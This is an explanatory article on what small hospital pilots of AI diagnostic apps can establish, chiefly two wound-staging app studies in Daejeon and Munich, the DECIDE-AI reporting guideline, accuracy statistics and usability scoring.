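# Small Hospital Studies of AI Diagnostic Apps: What They Can and Cannot Establish

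## What an early hospital study of an AI diagnostic app is

A pilot of an AI diagnostic app is a small first study of the app with real patients or staff, usually in a single hospital over a few weeks. Hospitals often first use image-reading software in a pilot, before anyone has run a large trial. The results tend to be a few numbers: a usability score, a rate of agreement with an expert, and sometimes a count of zero serious errors.

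In a typical case, an intensive care nurse photographs a wound with a phone, and about three seconds later the screen shows "Stage 2". The wound is a pressure injury, or bedsore, which is damage to skin and the tissue beneath it from lasting pressure. *Development and preliminary clinical validation of a mobile health application* (Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how treatment depends on the stage. At Stage 1 the skin is unbroken but has a lasting redness, and staff relieve the pressure and keep the skin clean. At Stage 2 part of the skin's thickness is gone, and the wound needs moisture and a protective dressing. At Stage 3 the wound extends through the skin to the fat, and someone has to remove dead tissue. At Stage 4 bone, tendon or muscle is exposed, and the patient may need surgery. If the app shows Stage 2 for a Stage 3 wound, the patient may get a dressing without having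 the dead tissue removed.

Nurses who stage pressure injuries by eye make the same mistakes. Earlier research cited by Sheng and colleagues found that their accuracy in routine practice ranged from 30% to 70%, which is why an app is attractive. In *Clinical Validation of Object Detection Models for AI-Based Pressure Injury Stage Classification*, Jang, Ihm and colleagues (2026) had ten nurses in Daejeon, South Korea, use an app for two weeks on 46 wounds. The app matched a wound specialist's stage for 40 of them, or 87%, and the nurses rated their satisfaction at 4.0 out of 5. The team had defined a critical error in advance as one that could cause serious harm, which here meant placing a wound two or more stages too low. The app made no such errors. Jang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, but they also write that the absence of critical errors confirmed the system's safety, which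 is a strong conclusion to draw from 46 wounds.

### How developers build such an app and researchers score it

To build a program that tells Stage 2 from Stage 3, developers collect photographs and a specialist labels each one with its stage. The program then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels, without anyone writing rules for telling the stages apart. A program can do well on these training images by, in effect, memorising them, so developers hold other images back. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, describe the usual division into a training set to teach the model, a validation set to fine-tune it, and a test set to see how well it handles cases that played no part in either.

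Jang and colleagues had 1,282 photographs from three campuses of one university hospital system. They trained several models on four fifths of the photographs and used the rest to compare them and pick the best. They kept all of a patient's photographs on the same side of the split so that a model could not score well by recognising a wound it had already seen. They then tested the chosen model on the 46 pilot wounds, because a model tends to score higher on images that were used to choose it. Calling this test "validation" can mislead readers. External validation means testing a fixed version of a tool on patients from places that did not supply its training data, and the Daejeon campus had supplied some of the training photographs.

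Answers are scored against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the true diagnosis. Jang and colleagues used the judgment of one specialist, who looked at the 46 images without knowing the app's or the nurses' answers. Sheng and colleagues, who tested a different app in Jiaxing, China, used two specialists and called in a third when they disagreed. In both studies the experts judged from photographs, so a picture that hides the depth of a wound may mislead both the experts and the app.

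The basic accuracy terms are easiest to see in a table with two rows and two columns. Sheng and colleagues tested their app on 52 photographs, 13 from each stage. Merging their results into deep wounds (Stages 3 and 4) and shallow ones (Stages 1 and 2) gives this:

| | Specialists: deep | Specialists: shallow |
|---|---|---|
| **App: deep** | 23 | 3 |
| **App: shallow** | 3 | 23 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Here the condition is a deep wound, and the app flagged 23 of 26, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, which was also 23 of 26. The app scores higher in the merged table than in the full one, where it named the exact stage in 42 of 52 photographs (81%).

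A nurse at the bedside doesn't know which column her patient is in. She knows only the row, and what she wants is the predictive value: the probability that the answer in front of her is right. In this table 23 of the 26 "deep" answers were right, again 88%, but that figure depends on half the test photographs showing deep wounds. Suppose a hospital has 260 pressure injuries and only 26 of them are deep. With the same sensitivity and specificity the app would flag 23 of the deep wounds, and it would also flag 27 of the 234 shallow ones. A "deep" answer would then be right 23 times in 50, or 46%. A "shallow" answer would be right 207 times in 210. The app hasn't changed at all, only the mix of patients. (Papers on machine learning often call sensitivity "recall" and the predictive value of a positive answer "precision".)

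All these percentages are imprecise because they come from small samples. A confidence interval, conventionally set at the 95% level, gives the range of true values compatible with the data. For the 40 correct answers out of 46, Jang and colleagues report an interval of 73.7% to 95.1%, so their result could have come from an app that gets anywhere from a twentieth to a quarter of all wounds wrong. For 23 out of 26, the interval is wider, from about 70% to 98%.

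### The stages of evaluation

A pilot study comes in the middle of a longer sequence of tests. The first tests use stored images to check whether the software can tell the conditions apart in pictures it has not seen before. This is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, but it leaves out most of what happens on a ward. *An artificial intelligence-enabled smartphone app for real-time pressure injury assessment* describes an early app for staging pressure injuries whose test under "realistic conditions" used printed photographs. Its developers acknowledged that it still needed testing on real wounds. Good scores at this stage often fall later. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* notes multi-site studies in which tools performed worse on new patients than on past data.

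The next stage is shadow mode, or a silent trial, in which the tool runs on real cases but its answers don't affect care. This shows whether the tool still works with the hospital's own patients, cameras and workflow. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it also reveals practical failures that don't appear in archived data, such as inputs that arrive late or not at all, or more alerts than staff can handle. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in shadow mode, radiologists never saw the outputs, and the team used the findings to prepare the hospital's safety case, the structured argument that a tool is acceptably safe for a stated use.

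Practice at this stage is uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all reported technical performance measures, but far fewer reported checking the tool's outputs against a diagnosis made in the clinic. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduces an international group that is working on guidance.

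In a small live study, staff see the tool's answers and may act on them. The Daejeon pilot was this kind of study, because nurses on their ordinary wound rounds saw the stage the app had assigned to each wound after writing down their own. This lets researchers find out whether staff manage to use the tool, what they do when they disagree with it, and what goes wrong. A large comparative study then compares care with and without the tool to test whether it improves decisions or outcomes. Once a hospital has adopted the tool, it has to monitor whether the tool keeps working as patients, equipment and software change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct research on how organisations actually monitor, adapt and retire their models.

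Tools do not always pass through these stages in order, or at all. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 commercially available devices that analyse eye images. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence, and another eight had one validation study each.

### DECIDE-AI

Small live studies had no reporting standard of their own until May 2022, when Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published DECIDE-AI in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. The guideline covers early, small-scale evaluation in live use, where the tool's answers can affect care. It does not cover shadow mode or studies that only compare an app's answers with experts' readings of the same photographs, even if nurses took those photographs at the bedside.

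To write the guideline, the team drew up 54 candidate items from the literature and existing guidance. Experts rated them in a Delphi process, a survey repeated in rounds so that participants can see the group's earlier answers before rating again. The two rounds involved 151 experts from 18 countries, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives. A panel of 16 then voted on each item, which needed 80% support to be included. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that the experts came disproportionately from Europe, especially Britain.

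The result is a checklist of 27 items. Ten, such as ethics approval and conflicts of interest, would suit almost any medical study, and the other 17 are specific to AI. Under these 17, a report on a wound app should state the app's intended use (the condition, patients, users, setting and role), the software version, how staff learned to use the app and what happened to poor photographs. It should also describe when and why nurses departed from the app's answer, and list significant errors with their rate, apparent cause and possible effect on care. Vasey and colleagues name four aims for reporting at this stage: proof of clinical utility at small scale, safety, human factors (how people and a device affect each other's work), and preparation for larger trials.

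DECIDE-AI compares this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look at safety and early signs of performance in small groups before a phase 3 trial measures efficacy at scale. Early results for an app don't justify routine use, just as phase 1 results don't justify prescribing a drug. But unlike a pill, an app has effects that depend on the nurse using it, and her skill with it may grow from week to week. The developers may also change the app during the study. DECIDE-AI accepts such changes at this stage if the researchers report when and why they were made.

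Vasey and colleagues treat a comparison group as optional, which may surprise readers used to clinical trials. Most of the early studies they found did have one, commonly the same clinicians working without the AI. They argue that studies at this point usually aren't meant to test comparative efficacy, and that researchers can often estimate the expected size of an effect from existing data on unassisted care. Small studies are also usually underpowered for efficacy, meaning that they have too few cases to detect a real difference reliably, and variation among both patients and users makes this worse. In the Daejeon pilot, for example, Jang and colleagues had the nurses record their own stage first so as to compare nurse and app, then judged 46 cases too few for a formal test. The argument for making a comparison optional is sound, but a pilot without one can't support the claim that the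 app does better than the nurses, however good its percentage looks.

DECIDE-AI sets out what authors should report, but following it does not show that they did the study well. Vasey and colleagues say so themselves. In their example, a team that never examined how users' performance changed with practice can satisfy the item on this by saying so and explaining why. A weak study could therefore satisfy every item if it were described candidly. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, the entry for DECIDE-AI in the main catalogue of such guidelines, gives the same warning. In November 2026 the entry still listed only the 2022 version.

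Reviews have found large gaps in how well studies follow the guideline. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for the eye disease glaucoma. On average, the studies met 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, and none reported on errors or usability. Gupta and colleagues examined six studies of decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure, most of which were about taking patients off ventilators. The median study covered 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items, and none reported whether the AI had made errors.

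These figures are better evidence about the state of the literature than about the guideline's influence. The glaucoma search ended in May 2023, a year after the guideline was published, and none of the 19 papers cited DECIDE-AI. Three of the six respiratory studies date from 2019 or earlier. The glaucoma reviewers also treated informed consent as the sign of an early clinical evaluation. This probably let in studies where an algorithm sorted consenting patients' scans but no clinician used it, so there were no users to describe. Even so, early clinical studies of AI often don't report what went wrong, which doesn't mean that there were no errors.

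### Four claims about one app

Whether a patient can rely on the app's answer depends on four claims: staff can use the app, it answers consistently, it is accurate, and patients are at least as well off with it as without it. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

The nurses' satisfaction score in Daejeon is relevant to the first claim. So is their estimate that the time for staging and documentation fell from between four and six minutes to about one, though they made that estimate from memory. Neither number shows whether the stages were correct, since people can be happy with a tool that misleads them.

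Consistency means that an app gives a wound the same stage when the wound is photographed again or with another phone. An app needs to be consistent, but consistency is easy to achieve. An app that called every wound Stage 2 would be perfectly consistent, and it would also have been right on the 55.7% of Jang and colleagues' photographs that showed Stage 2.

The 40 matches out of 46 are evidence of accuracy, but the interval given above is wide, and the evidence is only as reliable as the one specialist who set the reference standard.

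Benefit to patients is a separate claim from accuracy because it depends on what people do with the app's answer. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a 2026 review of AI for middle-ear disease, describes a study in which ten trainee doctors classified 71 eardrum images before and after seeing a model's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.0%, but the study did not measure treatment decisions or outcomes. According to the review, a tool can improve agreement with the reference standard and still lead to needless examinations or the wrong treatment. For pressure injuries, the relevant outcomes would be healing, infection and surgery, but the Daejeon team set out to measure accuracy, satisfaction and time. If an app mainly saves nurses' time, it might be enough to show that patients do no worse, but that also requires a comparison with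 patients whose nurses work without it.

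## Designing the pilot: two wound-care apps compared

Two pilots published in early 2026 tested apps that classify wounds from photographs, and they reached opposite results on whether such an app saves nurses time. One is the Daejeon pilot. The other took place at LMU Hospital in Munich, a university hospital with more than 2,000 beds, as part of the KIADEKU project. *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis* (Pinnekamp, Priester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 88 wound care sessions observed there, 45 before the nurses had the app and 43 with it. The choices each team made before its pilot began largely determined what it could conclude.

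| | Daejeon | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Task of the app | Stage a pressure injury | Tell a pressure injury from dermatitis, then grade it |
| Setting | One intensive care unit, two weeks | Seven wards, two phases between May 2023 and April 2025 |
| Users and cases | 10 nurses, 46 wounds | 88 nurses, 88 care sessions |
| Reference standard | One blinded specialist, from photographs | One unblinded team member, at the bedside |
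| Nurse's own answer recorded first | Yes | No |
| Comparison | The same nurses without the app (no figures published) | Other nurses, before the app arrived |
| Main outcomes | The app's accuracy | Time, task load, guideline adherence |
| Source of the time figures | Nurses' estimates | An observer's measurements |
| Registration | None mentioned | April 2023, before recruitment |

### Intended use, patients and users

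An app's intended use determines which wounds a pilot should include. The Daejeon app is for wounds that a nurse has already identified as pressure injuries, and it classifies them into four stages. The Munich app first predicts whether the patient has a pressure injury or incontinence-associated dermatitis, which is skin inflammation caused by long contact with urine or faeces, and then grades the condition's severity. In its early stages, this dermatitis looks much like a pressure injury. Nurses often mistake one for the other, and patients are then treated wrongly or late.

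A pilot of the Daejeon app can therefore show how well it stages wounds that someone has already identified as pressure injuries, but not what happens when a nurse photographs dermatitis by mistake. Jang and colleagues list the restriction to pressure injuries among their limitations. In the Munich pilot, a member of the study team checked each wound and admitted it only if it was a pressure injury or dermatitis in the pelvic region. If a patient had both, the two had to be far enough apart for the nurse to photograph them separately. The pilot never tested the app on surgical wounds or skin tears, so the app's scores describe how it performs after an expert has done some of the sorting.

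An app's intended use also includes its role. Jang and colleagues present theirs as both decision support and a teaching aid for new nurses, but their only evidence that it teaches is the nurses' comments. To test this, they would have needed to ask new nurses to stage wounds unaided before and after a period of using the app.

The ten Daejeon nurses assessed an average of four or five wounds each, while each Munich nurse took part in one session. When a study uses few nurses, its result depends heavily on how well those particular people take photographs, though the researchers can watch them improve. Using many nurses for one session each covers a wider range of users, but nearly all of them are beginners. Both hospitals relied on volunteers. Nurses who dislike new software probably stayed away, so neither team learned much about how reluctant staff would manage.

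How patients enter a study matters for similar reasons. Jang and colleagues describe their cases as consecutive. If that means they included every eligible wound in the order it appeared, nobody could have selected only the easy ones. Pinnekamp and colleagues left out patients who were dying or too unstable to turn, and 71 of their 88 sessions took place in intensive care. Their results apply mainly to intensive care patients who are stable enough to turn.

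### The reference standard and the nurse's own answer

The Daejeon specialist was blinded to the app's and the nurse's answers, so neither could influence her judgement, but she saw only what the camera had captured. In Munich, a trained nursing scientist from the study team assessed each wound in person. Someone at the bedside can look into a wound from several angles and do a blanch test, pressing on reddened skin to see whether it turns pale, which helps to tell a pressure injury from other redness.

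But the Munich team could not blind its observers, who knew whether the nurse had the app and may have seen its prediction. The study protocol, *Controlled Pilot Intervention Study on the Effects of an AI‐Based Application* (Pinnekamp, Rentschler and colleagues, 2025), called for an assessment separate from both the nurse's and the app's. A stricter version would have the assessor examine the wound in person and record a final answer before the nurse opens the app. That would combine the advantages of the two designs.

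For diagnoses that experts often disagree on, *High Time for Pathology AI* lists further options, including a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests and the patient's eventual outcome. Both wound pilots relied on one person's judgement of each wound, so neither shows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

Another choice is whether staff record their own answer before they see the app's, as the Daejeon nurses did. If nurses and app assess the same wounds, differences between patients can't explain a difference in accuracy. Jang and colleagues named the nurses' accuracy as a secondary outcome but published no figure for it. They should have reported how many wounds the nurses got right, even if the sample was too small for a formal test. Without that count, readers can't tell whether the app, at 87%, was more or less accurate than the nurses judging by eye.

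A fuller design would also record each nurse's final answer after she has seen the app's. Researchers could then count how often nurses changed a wrong answer to a correct one and how often they did the reverse. Jang and colleagues recommend that future studies measure nurses' accuracy when they use the app.

In Munich the nurses reviewed the app's predictions as they filled in the wound record, without first recording their own answer. This is closer to how they would use the app on an ordinary shift, since committing to an answer first may make people more careful than usual. The team can compare nurses who had the app with nurses who didn't, but can't tell whether any particular nurse changed her mind.

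### Shadow mode, live use and the comparison group

Both pilots were live, but not all of their questions required that. Shadow mode is enough to measure accuracy on incoming cases, but according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it cannot directly establish that a tool reduces workload or reporting time. The Daejeon team could have measured accuracy in shadow mode by having nurses take the photographs without seeing the app's answers. The satisfaction score and time estimates required nurses to see the answers.

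Shadow mode also makes a study easier to approve. Hospital governance teams could approve the British chest X-ray study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, as a service evaluation because it did not change patients' care. Hiding the app's answers from clinicians also rules out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that should raise doubt. A live study carries that risk but can show how clinicians behave when they see the answers. According to *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review, live studies can measure changes in clinicians' decisions, the timing of diagnosis, further testing and ultimately patient outcomes.

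The Munich team took precautions for live use. The app hid predictions of wound type when the model gave them a probability below 80%, and predictions of severity when the probability was below 60%. The team required nurses to confirm every entry themselves and stressed in training that the app was a prototype and could be wrong.

The comparison group determines whether a team can say that the app changed anything. Pinnekamp and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison, in which one group of nurses worked as usual and a later group used the app. This design is cheap and practical, but it mixes the app's effect with anything else that changed in the meantime. In Munich the first phase ended in January 2024 and the second ran from July 2024 to April 2025, which is long enough for staff and workloads to change. The mix of wounds also changed a little, as the team's tables imply 7 cases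 of dermatitis in the first phase and 12 in the second. In the protocol, Pinnekamp and colleagues also warn that the study's information events might make nurses more attentive to wounds.

Randomly assigning nurses or wards would have dealt with most of this, but the team lacked the resources. A before-and-after difference is still informative when the researchers can point to a specific cause. The Munich nurses either did a blanch test or didn't need to in 62% of sessions before the app and 88% with it. The app asked them to enter the result of that test, which is a convincing explanation for the increase. It would be harder to credit the app with an improvement in something it never mentioned.

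### Outcomes and registration

Pinnekamp and colleagues predicted that the app would reduce the time spent on care and documentation, lower the nurses' task load and improve their adherence to guidelines. They registered the study in April 2023, eight weeks before they recruited the first nurse. MedPath's *Personalized, evidence-based nursing care*, a copy of the registry entry made during recruitment, lists those three outcomes as primary. Registration matters most when a prediction fails. The app turned out to be slower, and the team could not make a more favorable result the primary outcome without the change being noticeable.

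The study measured task load with the NASA Task Load Index, a six-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a heavier load. Nurses averaged 46.9 with the app and 48.8 without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 8 points lower with the app to 4 points higher, so the study found no clear effect. Some nurses also had trouble understanding the questions. Usability scores were similar for the app and the old documentation system.

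Observers scored each session on five points of guideline adherence, and the average rose from 3.36 to 3.91. The blanch test and the grading of wounds improved most. Pressure relief rose from 67% to 77%, which could easily be chance, and protection of moist skin fell slightly, from 87% to 79%. In a regression that adjusted for other factors, only the type of ward, not use of the app, predicted adherence.

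The finding that the app made no difference after adjustment comes from an analysis that the team had not planned in that form, so readers should treat it as exploratory. The published protocol specified a regression that included the app, the nurse's experience, the severity of the wound and the workload of the shift. It left out the ward because the sample was too small for so many variables. The final analysis used a stepwise procedure, which adds and drops variables according to their statistical significance, and ward type was one of the candidates. There may have been good reasons for the change, since intensive care units have more nurses per patient. The protocol also included a check on how closely observers agreed with one another, but the results paper gives no figure for it. People outside the team can see these differences only because the protocol was public.

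Jang and colleagues report ethics approval for their study but mention no registration or published protocol. Readers therefore have no dated document to compare with the paper and can't tell whether the plan changed along the way.

### The Munich app's accuracy and the nurses' grading

Pinnekamp and colleagues scored the app with F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the predictive value of a positive answer. A perfect score is 1, and when the two figures differ widely, F1 stays close to the lower one. For example, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a predictive value of 0.3 give an F1 of 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

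The app was fairly good at telling the two conditions apart, scoring 0.89 for pressure injuries and 0.74 for dermatitis, but it was much worse at grading them.

| Category | Wounds | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure injury, Stage 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Pressure injury, Stage 2 | 18 | 0.70 |
| Pressure injury, Stage 3 (including deep tissue and unstageable injuries) | 12 | 0.29 |
| Pressure injury, Stage 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
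| Dermatitis 1A (redness, no infection) | 4 | 0.57 |
| Dermatitis 1B (redness, infection) | 0 | 0.00 |
| Dermatitis 2A (skin loss, no infection) | 5 | 0.00 |
| Dermatitis 2B (skin loss, infection) | 3 | no score |

The overall grading scores were 0.55 for pressure injuries and 0.29 for dermatitis, lower than the model had achieved on stored images. Some of the rows mean little, because a score of zero on a single Stage 1 wound may be due to chance. It is more worrying that the app graded none of the eight dermatitis wounds with skin loss correctly and did poorly on the deeper pressure injuries, for which a wrong answer can do the most harm. Pinnekamp and colleagues conclude that the model is not fit to classify wounds on its own and cannot replace an expert's assessment.

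The nurses' own grading still improved with the app. Among those who had identified the type of wound correctly, 13 of 41 chose the right category without the app and 25 of 38 with it, a rise from 32% to 66%. The nurses told the two conditions apart correctly in 91% of sessions without the app and 88% with it, even though the app was strong at this task. If its predictions had driven the nurses' performance, we would expect the opposite pattern. Pinnekamp and colleagues suggest that the app's written descriptions of the wound categories may explain the improvement. If so, much of the benefit came from something like a reference chart, which a hospital could provide without any AI. A third group of nurses, using the same app with its predictions switched off, would have separated the two explanations.

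### Critical errors

A team that wants to report an absence of serious errors has to decide beforehand what counts as one, because the definition determines how many cases could produce one. The Daejeon definition of a critical error is a wound staged two or more stages too low, so only Stage 3 and Stage 4 wounds could produce one. Jang and colleagues don't report how many of the 46 wounds were Stage 3 or 4. In their training photographs, 417 of 1,282 wounds (33%) were. If the pilot had the same mix, only about 15 wounds could have produced a critical error.

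The definition also leaves out a Stage 3 wound that the app calls Stage 2. When Jang and colleagues compared candidate models on stored images, they counted this mistake separately because it may delay a patient's move to more intensive treatment. They don't say which stages the app confused in its six errors in the pilot, so some of the six may have been this mistake. A definition based on treatment would count every deep wound that the app calls shallow. Sheng and colleagues' app made that error on 3 of 26 deep wounds.

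Jang and colleagues nevertheless describe the absence of critical errors as "confirming the system's safety and successful integration into clinical workflows". They also list as limitations that the study lasted two weeks, involved ten nurses, one health system and one expert, and excluded two types of wound, and they ask for longer studies with more people and for testing at independent hospitals. These limitations are a better guide than the claim of safety, particularly since zero critical errors in 46 cases would be compatible with a true rate of several percent even if every wound had been at risk of one.

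The Munich team reports that it observed no harms or unintended effects, but it does not define a critical error. Nurses using the app still identified the wrong condition in 5 sessions and chose the wrong category in another 13. If the team had defined a critical error in advance, it would have had to check whether any of those 18 mistakes could have hurt a patient, which depends on the wounds involved.

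### Why the time results point in opposite directions

In Munich, care and documentation took an average of 12.84 minutes with the app and 9.19 without it. The difference of 3.65 minutes (confidence interval 1.41 to 5.89) hardly changed when the team adjusted for the nurse's qualifications and the severity of the wound. In Daejeon, by contrast, nurses estimated four to six minutes without the app and about one minute with it. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things.

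One difference between the studies is how they measured time. At the end of each round, the Daejeon nurses compared how long the work seemed to have taken with the app against how long they remembered it usually taking. Jang and colleagues call the result indicative rather than definitive. In Munich, an observer recorded the time, following written rules for when to start and stop and which interruptions to exclude.

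People often misjudge how long their paperwork takes. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a 2026 study of software that drafts medical notes, found that physicians' estimates of their documentation time were well above the measured time they spent editing notes. The researchers suspect that the physicians were including related tasks such as prescriptions and referrals. They also cite earlier work in which health professionals overestimated documentation time, often by as much as double, though the estimates still correlated moderately with the measurements. If the Daejeon nurses remembered the old routine as taking twice as long as it did, it really took two or three minutes, and the saving was one or two minutes rather than three to five.

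A recalled change may be even less reliable than a recalled duration. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* compared American doctors' impressions of whether new billing rules had reduced their documentation time with data from the electronic record system. Measured time had fallen from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, but the change in a doctor's measured time did not predict the change the doctor perceived. The Munich results fit this pattern, since sessions with the app took longer but nurses reported no heavier load. If the team had relied on impressions alone, it might have missed the extra minutes.

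The teams also timed different tasks. The Munich measurement began when the nurse removed the old dressing and included the dressing change, which no image-reading software can shorten. The Daejeon estimate covered only assessment and documentation, and it left out the extra time needed when the app's confidence was low and the nurse asked a specialist. The Daejeon nurses also had to stage each wound by eye before opening the app, so the one-minute figure presumably covers only the work after that.

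An older study shows that the time an app saves depends on which steps are timed. Mohammed, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A time motion study of manual versus artificial intelligence methods*, had staff at a Californian clinic time their work on 115 wounds, using both a camera and ruler and a wound app. The app's maker employed some of the researchers. The manual method took 2 minutes 53 seconds. The app took 54 seconds, or 1 minute 52 seconds including the upload of measurements to the patient's record. Counting the upload cuts the saving from about two minutes to one.

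The Munich app also gave nurses more to do. They had to enter the patient's mobility, continence and sensation, trace the edge of the wound by hand, mark the edges of a calibration patch, and check each entry the AI had filled in, but they no longer had to transfer photographs from a camera to a computer. Pinnekamp and colleagues did not assess how complete the old records were, so the extra minutes may have produced better documentation.

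Finally, the Munich nurses were used to the old system and new to the app. They had received training and a chance to try the app, but the team timed each of them only once. The Daejeon nurses were also beginners, so inexperience can't explain the whole contrast. But it may have affected the two results differently, because an observer's timing includes every hesitation over an unfamiliar screen, while a nurse estimating her own time may leave those pauses out.

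The Munich figures are good evidence that sessions took longer when nurses at that hospital first used that app. They don't show whether the nurses would speed up with practice, but a team could find out by timing the same people at their first, tenth and thirtieth sessions. The Daejeon figures are evidence that nurses felt the app was quicker. To test whether it was quicker, an observer would have to time assessment and documentation with and without the app, including cases that ended with a call to the specialist.

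## Measuring whether staff can use the app

Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users can do specified tasks with a tool in a specified setting. Researchers use "usability testing" to mean two different activities. In one, people try an app and then rate it on a questionnaire. In the other, an observer watches them attempt set tasks and records use errors, which are actions or omissions that lead to a result other than the one intended. Only the second shows whether people can do the tasks, because a questionnaire records how they felt about the app.

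Satisfaction ratings and task tests can give very different impressions of the same product. In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026), 22 intensive care nurses tried a monitoring system at a mock nurse station in Seoul. The system gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that staff can set. The nurses rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5. But only 45% managed to set the limit, because the button was hard to see, and only 55% found the screen that shows how a patient's score has changed over time.

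In another task, 73% of the nurses succeeded in confirming how severe an alarm was. The team classed this task as critical, meaning that a use error could lead to death or permanent injury. Colour caused some of the errors. The nurses' previous system marked severity in red, yellow and cyan, while the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow.

Félix, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia*, found something similar in two Portuguese care homes. They studied PainChek, an app that scans the face of a person who can't describe their pain and combines the result with a checklist to give a pain score. After two training sessions, 19 caregivers attempted nine tasks. At least 18 succeeded at each of eight tasks, but only 8 could start an assessment, break off and save it for later. The caregivers still gave the app an average rating of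 1.9 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), better than the published average of 2.8 for other software, most of it unrelated to health. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes PainChek. Interruptions are common in care homes and on hospital wards, so the difficulty with saving an unfinished assessment matters more than the overall rating suggests.

Ratings miss such failures partly because people don't always notice their own mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives the example of a user who makes several errors but has no complaints when interviewed afterward. Its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), therefore treats interviews only as a supplement to observation.

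People may also call an app easy to use out of politeness, or because they expect to do better next time. In *WoundAIssist*, Borst, Riedmann and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of a wound app, which did not yet contain any AI, with 11 patients at a German skin clinic. Six of them couldn't book an appointment in the app without help. In interviews afterwards, all 11 said they would find it easy.

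### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale, or SUS, is a widely used questionnaire with ten statements about a product. Users rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so a person who ticks 5 for every statement gets a score in the middle of the range.

Researchers calculate the score by subtracting 1 from each answer to an odd-numbered statement and subtracting each answer to an even-numbered statement from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and more points always mean a better opinion. The total is at most 40, so multiplying it by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

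Kurban, Khassenov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence–enhanced mapping of the international classification of functioning, disability and health*, published every answer from their seven respondents, which allows a worked example. Their app, MedQuest, collects hospital patients' answers to health questionnaires, and a language model then turns the results into standard codes for how well a person can function. The seven were clinicians in Astana, Kazakhstan, and the third of them answered as follows:

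| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
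| 8. It is cumbersome | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| **Total** | | **33** |

The score is 33 × 2.5 = 82.5. The paper prints 85.0 for this clinician, and 82.5 for another whose answers work out at 77.5. Applying the rule to all seven sets of answers gives a mean of 92.9. The printed individual scores average 93.9, but Kurban and colleagues report a mean of 86.8. The clinicians clearly liked the app on any of these figures, but the reported mean doesn't follow from the published answers. Few pilots publish enough detail for readers to check the scoring.

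A score of 82.5 is not a percentage, so it doesn't mean that users completed 82.5% of their tasks or that 82.5% of them were satisfied. Someone who answers 3 to every item, having no opinion either way, scores 50. Researchers commonly treat 68 as average for products in general, and Kurban and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which digital health apps averaged 77. A score in the high 70s is therefore ordinary for a health app.

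Researchers also attach adjectives to ranges of SUS scores. In the version that Oh and colleagues use, scores from 50.9 to 71.3 are "OK", scores from 71.4 to 85.4 are "good", and those from 85.5 to 90.8 are "excellent". Their own monitor scored 67.3, which is "OK" and less favorable than the result of the team's satisfaction survey of the same 22 nurses. But "OK" is still too favorable a label for a system on which more than half the nurses couldn't set the alarm limit.

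With few respondents, the mean is also imprecise. Jesus, Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *TeleGlaukos*, collected SUS answers from 18 patients and 4 eye doctors who had used a Portuguese web platform for reporting glaucoma symptoms between hospital visits. The mean was 79.4, with a confidence interval of 71.5 to 87.4, which runs from the bottom of "good" into "excellent". Individual scores ranged from 25 to 100. Leaving out one score of 25 would raise the mean only to 82.0, so a reader who saw just the mean would not know that somebody found the platform close to unusable. In a pilot this small, it is worth finding out what went wrong for that person.

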